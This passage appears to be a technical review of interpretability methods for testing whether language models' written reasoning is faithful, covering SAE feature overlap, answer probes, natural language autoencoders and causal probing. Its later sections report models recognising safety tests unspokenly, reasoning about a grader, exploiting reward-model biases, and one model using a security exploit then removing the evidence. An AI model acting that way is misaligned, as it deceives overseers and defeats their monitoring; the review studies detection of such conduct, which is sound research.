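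Wang and colleagues compared the shared features with several other groups. One control removed the same number of random features that were active only in the direct pass. Another, the norm-matched control, added such features until their combined contribution to the activation was as long as that of the shared ones. They also removed the strongest features of the direct pass, whether shared or not. The table shows the average drop in probability on LogiQA, a set of logic questions:

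| Model | Shared / unshared features | Δp, shared | Δp, random unshared | Δp, norm-matched | Δp, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 / 4.2 | 0.145 | 0.068 | 0.065 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 54.9 / 45.1 | 0.512 | 0.178 | 0.110 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.0 / 39.0 | 0.642 | 0.172 | 0.141 | 0.678 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 40.6 / 27.6 | 0.197 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.222 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 56.7 / 36.4 | 0.356 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.378 |

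The shared features clearly matter more than the ones in the controls, but the controls were not a fair match. On average, every model had fewer unshared features than shared ones, so there often weren't enough to remove the same number. The norm-matched control may have removed too little for the same reason. Removing the strongest features had almost the same effect as removing the shared ones, which suggests that they are largely the same features. If so, the shared features may matter because they are strong, rather than because the reasoning also activates them.

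Another control removed features that were active only after the reasoning. Their strength in the direct pass is zero, so by the formula, removing them should change nothing there. The average drops were still between 0.008 and 0.096, so part of the measured effect must come from something else, such as errors in the SAE's reconstruction of the activation.

### Whether the written reasoning was faithful

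Suppose a model chooses option B as soon as it reads the question, then writes a justification that doesn't affect its answer. Just before it answers, both activations will probably contain features for the topic, the multiple-choice format and the choice of B. Their overlap will then be high, and removing the features for B will lower the probability of B, so the justification would still score well. Keeping only cases where both passes agree makes this error more likely.

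Wang and colleagues tried to rule out features that only represent the answer. They recorded which features each answer letter activates on its own and kept those features when removing the others. The removal still had 99.7 per cent of its original effect. This check could miss features that represent the decision to answer B, since they may not be active when the model only reads the letter B. The researchers also tried keeping features that were shared in more than 90 per cent of questions, since these might reflect the format. On average 87 per cent of the effect remained, but on LogiQA only 49 per cent remained for Gemma-2 9B and 30 per cent for Llama.

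The measure can also fail in the other direction, because the two passes may share few features even when the reasoning is faithful. This could happen if the model needs its written steps to work out an answer that it would otherwise recall or guess. It could explain why average Δp was lowest on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, at 0.037 to 0.169, although Δp also can't exceed the probability the model originally gave to the answer.

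The result also depends on the layer. For Llama on LogiQA, Δp averaged 0.145 across layers but reached 0.350 in the highest-scoring layer. Wang and colleagues suggest reporting either the peak or the average. Reporting the peak favours high scores, and so does NeuroFaith's rule of accepting a match in any activation.

Neither overlap nor Δp depends on the content of the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues compare that content with the features only in case studies, where a language model describes each feature in words. They find features that have large effects but are missing from the written reasoning. One of their examples of unfaithful reasoning can be recognized from the text alone. When asked which characteristics people are not born with, Gemma-2 2B wrote that skills come from experience and that genetics determines height, then chose height.

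A more direct test would be to replace the reasoning with filler text or with reasoning written for another question, keep the cases in which the answer stays the same, and measure overlap and Δp again. If both remained as high as before, they could not be evidence that the original reasoning was faithful. In a small comparison using Llama on LogiQA, Δp had a rank correlation of only about 0.10 with existing tests that edit the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the tests measuring different things. They say Δp measures "causal cross-path feature reuse", which is a narrower claim than that the model followed the reasoning it wrote.

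## Reading the answer before the written reasoning

Another way to test written reasoning is to check what the model had computed before writing it. If a probe can predict the final answer from activations at the end of the question, the model may have already settled on that answer and written the reasoning to fit. Researchers call such reasoning post-hoc. They call it performative when the model keeps deliberating in text after its answer can be read from its activations. A good probe score isn't enough to show that the model had settled on an answer, because a probe may be able to predict the answer before then.

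### A probe on the last token before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, studied five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is a plausible sentence about sport. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activation at the final colon. The probe's direction was the difference between the average activation before a "yes" and the average before a "no". They calculated it from 500 questions per task and tested it on 500 others.

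They also checked how much the answers depended on the reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, or with an edited version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models:

| Task | AUROC of the probe | Answers changed by removing the reasoning (%) | Answers changed by misleading reasoning (%) |
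|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

The probes were almost perfect on anachronisms, yet misleading reasoning changed most of the answers. They were much weaker on logical deduction, but removing the reasoning still rarely changed an answer. The models could apparently work out many of those answers from the question at the last moment, without the answers being readable at the colon. Probe accuracy at that position is therefore a poor guide to whether the reasoning affects the answer.

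Cox and colleagues suggest that the probes did worst on logic because the models work out those answers while reasoning. Reasoning did improve accuracy most on that task, but the differences between models don't fit this explanation well. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points on logic from reasoning and had the highest AUROC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest.

To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, researchers added multiples of it to the activations while the model wrote. This changed the answer in over half of cases. Random directions of the same length changed up to about half of the answers, which is what guessing between two options would produce. The probe's direction always changed more answers than random directions did, most clearly in the largest models.

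The steered models justified their new answers in different ways. One had originally judged "telling on people" inappropriate, but after steering it wrote that this was "also known as whistleblowing" and commendable, and answered yes. Another correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. A language model classified 200 of the changed responses. As in the first example, 47 had false premises that supported the answer. Another 40 had true premises that didn't support it, as in the second example, and 108 had false premises that didn't support it.

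Cox and colleagues argue that cases like the limes show that the answer bypasses the written reasoning. But the steering began after the colon, so it never altered the activation that the probe had read. It also continued through the answer, so it could have pushed the model towards "no" just as the model wrote "no". A closer test would change only the activation at the colon. In GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, a probe for anachronisms scored above 0.9, but steering had barely more effect than steering in random directions.

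### Following the answer through the reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. At each point in the reasoning, they predicted the final answer in three ways: by applying a probe, by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once ("forced answering"), and by asking another language model, the monitor, which option the text so far favoured.

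A linear probe reads the activation of one token. Boppana and colleagues also trained attention probes, which combine the activations of all the tokens so far. In its simplest form, such a probe calculates:

p = softmax(W Σₜ aₜhₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, and aₜ is the weight the probe gives it. The probe learns which activations to weight heavily. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, the best attention probe was 87.98 per cent accurate and the best linear probe 31.85 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. These are averages over all positions, including late ones where the answer may already have appeared in the text. But even if the attention probe had been perfect in the second half of the positions, it would have averaged about 76 per cent in the first half, so it could usually read the answer early.

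The probe and forced answering started far ahead of the monitor on MMLU, but on GPQA-Diamond all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how much the methods' rates of improvement differed. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, and they conclude that the model reasons performatively on easy questions and genuinely on hard ones. For GPT-OSS, the two differences were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

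The monitor was at a disadvantage in this comparison. It was instructed not to solve the question and to answer "N/A" rather than guess, while the other two methods could use everything the model had computed from the question. The gap shows that the text had not yet revealed an answer, but not that the text was misleading. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, explains in its summary of the study, *Reasoning Theater*, that "performative" isn't meant to imply deception.

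Boppana and colleagues also had the monitor mark every step where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout. These responses had 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The paper's abstract says that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading, but the two rates differ only by a factor of about two. Harder questions could cause both the lower confidence and the backtracking.

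In some responses, the model reconsidered at the same point that the probe's reading shifted. On a question about Python, the probe favoured the answer for Python 2 until step 38, when the model's reasoning identified the question as being about Python 3, and then both the reading and the reasoning changed. The timing was inconsistent overall. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's reading. This did not happen on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed with the number of steps examined. Even backtracking that reflects real uncertainty may not affect the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the causal contribution of each reasoning step and found that only a small share drove the model's prediction.

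### Whether the model already knows the answer

The linear probe's failure shows that most tokens don't carry the final answer in a form that one linear probe can read at every position. This counts against the idea that the model keeps its answer readily available throughout the reasoning. It doesn't contradict Cox and colleagues, whose probes always read the same token and were trained separately for each task.

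The answer may instead be stored at a few tokens. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports that, at the end of each option's text, models record whether that option seems correct. Later tokens can retrieve this through the model's attention. An attention probe may therefore reflect what the model can access better than a linear probe does.

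However, an attention probe also does more computation of its own, and it can combine information from tokens that the model never combines. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it scored only 28.24 per cent. But this control is as weak as the shuffled labels discussed earlier, since even a probe able to solve the questions would score poorly on random labels.

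Forced answering is better evidence because the model answers without help from a probe, and on MMLU it was also accurate from the start. But forcing an answer makes the model compute one, so the result shows only that the model could have answered at that point, not that it had already decided.

### Clue, first guess or commitment

An early prediction of the answer could mean that the probe is using clues in the question to solve it. The probe might also be reading a first guess, which the reasoning goes on to test, or a commitment, which the reasoning won't change. These explanations predict different results in other tests:

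| What the probe uses | A classifier that sees only the question's text | Misleading reasoning replaces the original | Early activation swapped, written reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clues in the question | does about as well | no clear prediction | answer stays |
| First guess | does worse | answer often changes | answer usually stays |
| Commitment | does worse | answer stays | answer changes |

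*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, includes the text-only control. Probes did only modestly better than a classifier based on word frequencies before the reasoning, but much better after it. Much of what the early probes could predict could therefore be predicted from the wording of the prompt.

Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67 per cent of the anachronism questions right. If "yes" and "no" were correct equally often, a probe that always found the correct answer would predict the model's answers with an AUROC of roughly 0.67 to 0.80, depending on how the mistakes were distributed. The actual probe scored 0.988, so it must have predicted many of the mistakes too, and is unlikely to have been simply solving the questions. The wording of the questions might also predict the mistakes, which a text classifier trained on the model's own answers would test.

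Researchers can distinguish a guess from a commitment by checking whether the answer stays the same as the reasoning continues. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of each answer after every reasoning step. They often found a single step at which the model went from changing guesses to a stable answer, well before the reasoning ended. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) shows why a probe can't replace this measurement. In arithmetic problems, probes could read carried digits from the prompt, but the answer the model gave when stopped early kept changing and usually became stably correct only near the end. Late in the reasoning, a probe may also detect that the model is about to write the answer, a signal that *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates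 from the final answer.

A first guess can also last because each reasoning step confirms it, so evidence of persistence needs to be combined with an intervention that distinguishes an answer chosen before the reasoning from one chosen during it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction for the answer token from the activations, which changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55 per cent of cases. This shows that the direction matters, but removing it could disrupt the answer in either case.

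Giving the model misleading reasoning is a more informative test. By this test, many of the anachronism answers in Cox and colleagues' study look like first guesses, while the social judgements look more like commitments. The test is still artificial, since a model may defer to text it would never have written. In ordinary use, an early guess might also shape the reasoning, which would then be biased but still affect the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that unfaithful reasoning often isn't purely post-hoc. Researchers could measure how much of the guess's influence passes through the text by swapping the early activation twice, once with the written reasoning held fixed and once with the model free to write new reasoning.

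### Probes trained on unfaithful examples

A probe can also learn to separate faithful from unfaithful reasoning directly. In *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026) found that linear probes could do this to some extent in middle and late layers. Steering along such directions achieved what they call monitorability recovery rates of up to 46 per cent, with side effects below 5 per cent.

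Such probes need labelled examples, and the labels usually come from the model's behaviour. A common method is to ask the model a question with and without a hint, such as the expert's choice in Eftekharizadeh's experiments. If the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, its reasoning is labelled unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that this confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. In some models, over half of the flagged examples were faithful by other measures.

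*Drop the Act* (2026) used a different behavioural label, the results of forced answering, to train probes for performative reasoning. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.924 to 0.991, which measure how well they reproduce the labels. If a model could have answered early but still used its later reasoning, even a probe that had learned the labels perfectly would classify that reasoning as performative.

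Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested whether probes trained on one kind of label also work on another. Each of their three sources of labels had its own weakness:

- **Instructions.** They told models to justify a given correct answer, and compared the result with genuine solutions. Probes could tell the two apart in all seven models tested, but did not detect the reasoning that human annotators had judged unfaithful.
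- **Hints.** They collected problems that a model first got wrong and then got right after a hint it didn't mention. Probes scored 0.752 for Llama and 0.835 for Qwen, but probes that saw only the question already scored 0.646 and 0.664. When the researchers asked the models again without a hint, they solved 59 per cent of these problems, so some of the original switches may have been due to chance.
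- **Human judgements.** In the benchmark they used, 69 per cent of the reasoning labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers. Simply knowing that an answer was wrong predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.696, so a probe could do well by detecting errors.

Angdembay and colleagues therefore examined right and wrong answers separately. A probe for Llama could still detect unfaithful reasoning among wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.67, and one for Qwen could detect it among right answers, with an AUROC of 0.701. Neither worked on the other group. The hint-trained probes transferred to the human labels in only some cases. Those trained on mathematics problems averaged 0.616 on wrong answers for Llama and 0.484 for Qwen. The benchmark's documentation also swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have mixed up the two groups.

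One of the benchmark's automatic measures did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.349 against the human labels. It deletes reasoning steps one at a time and treats the reasoning as more faithful if the model's confidence in its answer changes more. A probe that learned to reproduce this measure exactly would rank about two in three pairs of faithful and unfaithful examples the wrong way round. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved the problem can recover a missing step, while one that is justifying a fixed answer may depend on every step.

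## Turning activations into text

A probe can only find the concept in its training labels, so it won't reveal a goal or belief that the auditor never thought to look for. Several newer methods have a language model describe an activation in ordinary words instead. These descriptions are easy to read, but each one is an explanation that someone has to check.

### Patchscopes and latent interpretation tuning

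These methods involve two models. The target is the model under study, and the describer puts the target's activations into words. The describer is often a copy of the target.

Patchscopes, which NeuroFaith uses to look for the bridge in two-hop questions, needs no training if the target and the describer are copies of the same model. The experimenter runs the target on a text and saves one token's activation. The experimenter then runs the describer on a separate prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and replaces one of the describer's activations with the saved one. The text that the describer generates next is the description.

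Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the describer to answer questions about activations. The training examples come from conversations in which the answer is already known, for instance because an earlier instruction told the target what to talk about. The experimenter inserts every token's activations from one layer of the target into the describer's first layer, then asks a question.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether these methods reveal anything that the target's input doesn't. They used an existing benchmark with six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Their baseline gave the describer the text and the question but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers:

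| Method | What the describer receives | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | activations of all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | activation of one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Baseline | text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did worst even though it had many attempts at each question. The researchers inserted the activation into every layer of the describer in turn and counted the question as correct if any of the outputs contained the right answer. The baseline shows that a describer could reach the same score as LIT without the activations, though it doesn't prove that LIT ignored them.

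### Whose knowledge the description contains

A describer could also rebuild the input text from the activations and then answer the question itself. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to rebuild the text from the target's activations at layer 15. They gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama, which again averaged 0.64.

They then trained only the target on biographies of invented people, so that the two models had learned different facts. In one version, each person's country, food and hobbies matched what the name suggested, and LIT named the right country 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled these facts among the people, that fell to 3 per cent. The describer's answers also fitted the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, which suggests that it inferred them from the names. In a third version, with made-up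 names and attributes, both methods scored zero on every question.

The target had learned the facts, but it may not have retrieved them at the layers and tokens that the methods read, which could also explain those zeros. In a later version with at most ten possible answers to each question, even a linear probe on the target's activations was right only about a quarter of the time.

In the reverse test, whose results are harder to explain away, only the describer had learned about the invented people. A method that reported just the target's knowledge should therefore have done no better than chance. LIT averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. When both models had learned the facts, the averages were 0.24 and 0.35. Lucky guesses probably account for part of these scores, but whether the target knew the answers made no visible difference. An auditor who relied on such a describer could credit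 the target with knowledge that only the describer has.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a method that needs no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The describer turns an activation h into a short text z. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. If R(z) is the rebuilt activation, training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

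L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

The pair is called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Its usual score is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstructions account for:

variance explained = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the describer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. This objective doesn't require readable text, and when the researchers started from plain copies of the target, the describer produced nonsense. So they first asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a given text, and trained both models on its summaries. A penalty then kept the describer close to the style of these summaries. The reconstructions explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance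 after the first stage, and between 60 and 80 per cent after the full training in three Claude models.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written the next line. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description and rebuilt activations from both versions. When they pushed the model's activation along the difference between the two, about half of the couplets ended with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

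In five tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, the descriptions became more informative during training. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification test for Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are useful for comparing NLAs but don't rule out the problem Li and colleagues found. The researchers also checked whether the two models were using a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on their ordinary meaning.

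The descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a chronicle that the text never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which describes an experiment that retrained NLAs on false descriptions, reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were accurate 64 per cent of the time for themes, 28 per cent for named entities and 24 per cent for details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for recurring themes and try to confirm them with other methods.

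Each NLA also reads only one layer. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so running it on every token of a long conversation would take too much compute. The describer is a full language model, so it could infer something that the activation doesn't contain.

### Looking for unspoken awareness of tests

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic used NLAs to check whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. The researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that 16 per cent of responses were flagged in a test of destructive coding and 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with fewer than 1 per cent in real conversations.

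As with NeuroFaith's repeated readings, false matches can add up over 50 descriptions. Independent errors in 0.6 per cent of descriptions would flag 26 per cent of responses. But they would have flagged real conversations just as often, so they can't explain the difference. The describer might still make more false matches when a text looks like a benchmark.

Nobody can observe whether the model believes it's being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect this belief. They compared tests with real use, and they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic. The rate of flagged responses fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the changes were within the margin of error. They also pushed the model's activations along a direction found by comparing prompts that announced a test with prompts that didn't. Pushing towards the announcement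 produced more references to tests, and pushing away produced fewer.

The philosophical critique *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond in the same way. One description that counted as awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognise the format of a coding problem without suspecting that anyone is testing its behaviour. The three experiments therefore support the claim that the NLA detects something related to tests, but they don't show that this something is a belief.

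The method also misses cases. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected this suspicion. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. An auditor therefore can't treat the absence of suspicion in the descriptions as evidence that the model was unaware of the test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had an AI agent audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in a reward model, a system that scores answers during training. The biases led to odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, the agent found the underlying motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one.

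Both halves of that NLA started as copies of the audited model, which was trained on documents about the biases. The describer might have drawn the explanation from that training rather than from the activation. This matters little for discovering the motive, since the audited model learned from the same documents, but a description doesn't prove that the motive was present in a particular activation.

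Anthropic has since made NLAs a regular part of its audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that NLAs revealed apparent reasoning about a grader during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. In another case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview used a security exploit and then removed the evidence. The NLA descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. The removal was visible in the model's actions, so the NLA contributed the motive, which is harder to check.

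### What reconstruction shows about each sentence

If the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must contain enough information to identify that activation, but it doesn't have to be true. Suppose the describer for the small network that chooses between "is" and "are" wrote "the subject is plural" whenever h1 was +1 and "the subject is singular" whenever h1 was −1. The reconstructor would learn to turn "plural" into +1 and "singular" into −1, so it would rebuild h1 perfectly even though every description was false.

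*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found private codes of this kind in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes. In all five ordinary training runs, the reconstructor came to rely on some false wording. For the affected parts of the descriptions, it depended on the wording in 53 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with 8 to 23 per cent for a second reconstructor trained separately. Much of the code's meaning was therefore private to the original pair.

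In larger NLAs, a more common problem may be that many sentences hardly affect the score. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with the claims that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the second claim, which is the one an auditor would care about, could be false or missing without making the reconstruction worse.

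Dingeto tested a publicly released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B by changing individual claims in its explanations to false alternatives. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2 per cent noticeably affected the reconstruction when changed. The true figure is probably higher, because a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to test any single claim reliably.

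Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested one released NLA on two tasks. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstructor's output was closer to the original activation when it was given that activation's description than when it was given a description of another conversation. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", the original description produced the closer output only 60.2 per cent of the time. With a standard error of 6.7 points, this isn't clearly better than chance. Denamganaï assumes that the original descriptions are true, but such descriptions often contain false details. If the claim was already false before it was changed, neither version was true, which would push the result towards 50 per cent.

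The retraining experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* is the most direct test of whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. One NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B was trained normally, and another started from descriptions that Claude had written to be false.

| Starting descriptions | Variance explained after training | Accurate claims before reinforcement learning (%) | Accurate claims after it (%) |
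|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21 | 7.6 |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.7 |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well, though over 99 per cent of its claims were inaccurate. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less accurate. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which probably helps explain the good reconstruction. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each normal description, which covers the last token, explained 67 per cent of the variance. The experiment used a small model and little training data, and the Opus 4.6 NLA was far more accurate. But that NLA explained only 61 per cent of the variance, so it would have ranked last on reconstruction.

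Bazzani and Mossing saw the same divergence within single training runs. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tested them on tasks with known answers. All scores improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became less useful for identifying when a book was written or how the model solved a math problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.

They also found that Qwen3-8B usually identified an author's age group, native language or historical period more accurately from the descriptions than from the text itself, so these NLAs passed a text-only control that LIT had failed. This shows that the activations carry the information, but not that Qwen had already drawn the conclusion. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text contained clues that Qwen3-8B had missed. The describer might have inferred the answer from those clues itself, since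 its initial training used descriptions by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The NLAs did not get better after the early steps at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. They cite a finding that adding NLAs to the transcript did not improve predictions of how edits to a prompt would change behaviour.

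Adding a reward for accurate claims during the last 50 training steps, to reduce invented detail, made claims about the text substantially more accurate. Using a similar reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. In both cases the reward covered only what a judge could check against the text and its likely continuations. According to the judge's instructions, claims about the model's inner state "earn nothing and cost nothing". Readers who find the checkable claims more reliable may also come to trust the claims about inner state more, although the reward did nothing to make those claims true.

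### Training a model on interpretability results

Another way to train a describer is to give it the results of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, do this for three kinds of question: what kinds of input activate a feature, how the output changes when an experimenter patches an activation, and how it changes when a hint is missing from the prompt. If T(M, q) is the method's answer to question q about model M, training minimises:

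L = −E[log p(T(M, q) | q)]

The describer therefore learns to give the method's answer a high probability. The researchers compared describers that started as copies of the target with describers that started as another model. The target is Llama 3.1 8B and the other model is Qwen3-8B in the first two rows of the table, and they are swapped in the last two. All scores are out of 100.

| Task | Copy of the target | Other model |
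|---|---|---|
| Describe features from an SAE | 76.2 | 70.3 |
| Describe whole activations | 49.7 | 21.1 |
| Predict the result of patching | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Predict the effect of removing a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 |

Without this training, Qwen scored only 5.0 on patching and 8.9 on hints. Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, Llama reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final performance, depending on the measure.

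The advantage, which Li, Guo and colleagues call "privileged access", seems to come mainly from having similar activations, and a model can also benefit from it when describing another model. Llama 3 8B, an earlier and closely related model, described the features of Llama 3.1 8B just as well, scoring 77.0. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 12.6 on whole activations, but 33.8 after the researchers trained a mapping between the two models' activations.

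The reference answers in the first task were labels that a language model had written from texts that activated each feature. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that had the lowest possible score for agreement with these labels. About 27 per cent were mistakes by the describer, 18 per cent involved features so rarely active that they were hard to describe, and in 11 per cent the judge was wrong. In the other 43.5 per cent, the label was poor. For example, one feature responded to phrases such as "rather than", which the describer correctly identified as comparisons and contrasts, but the label mentioned technical terms about computation.

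A describer can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on, perhaps because random mistakes in the labels partly cancel out, but it would still learn any consistent mistakes. In a test of how well descriptions predict where a feature is active, the describer scored 45.1 and the original labels 43.3. However, the model that made those predictions was also trained on labels from the same database. One can trust the descriptions only as far as one trusts the labels, or a separate check showing that the descriptions are better.

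The answers about patching and hints are measured effects, so they don't depend on anyone's labels, but they are only as informative as the experiments that produced them. In the patching task, the researchers averaged an activation over a block of layers and inserted that average into every layer of the block. A describer could predict every result of this edit correctly and still be wrong about how the model works without it.

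## When checking one proxy with another is circular

An experimenter who edits a concept in an activation can check whether the edit worked by training another probe. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used this check to score edits in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. Nobody can directly inspect which value of a concept a model encodes, so they train a validation probe, separate from any probe that guided the edit, and compare its predictions before and after the edit.

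### Scoring an edit with a second probe

Suppose an edit is meant to change a subject's number from singular to plural. Let P be the validation probe's probabilities for the edited activation, and P* the probabilities that a perfect edit would produce. The distance δ between them is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it runs from 0 to 1. Completeness is:

completeness = 1 − δ(P, P*)

A counterfactual edit gives the concept a new value, so P* puts all the probability on that value. A removal should leave no trace of the concept, so P* gives each of its k values the same probability. For removals, Canby and colleagues multiply δ by k/(k−1), which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

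Intervention selectivity uses a validation probe for a different concept, one that should stay the same:

intervention selectivity = 1 − δ(P after, P before) / m

Here m is the largest distance possible from the original probabilities. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

For example, if the first probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after the edit, completeness is 0.9. If the second probe's probability of "singular" for another noun falls from 0.8 to 0.6, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.82. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low reliability, because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower score.

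Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using Wikipedia sentences with the verb missing. In "the boy with the keys ... the door", for example, BERT had to prefer "locks" to "lock". The target concept was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the concept to preserve was the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys"), which shouldn't affect the verb.

Canby and colleagues took two precautions. They trained the validation probes on 40 per cent of the sentences and the probes that guided the edits on a different 40 per cent, and kept the rest for testing. In ordinary text, the grammatical numbers of the two nouns are correlated, so a probe for one may partly rely on the other. They therefore also removed this correlation from the validation probes' training data, but left it in the guiding probes' data because experimenters often can't remove such correlations.

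In the final layer, the validation probes were 99.4 per cent accurate for the subject and 88.4 per cent for the other noun. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because that noun was singular about 81.5 per cent of the time. The table shows each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Intervention selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
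| AlterRep | counterfactual, linear | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | counterfactual, non-linear | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | counterfactual, non-linear | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
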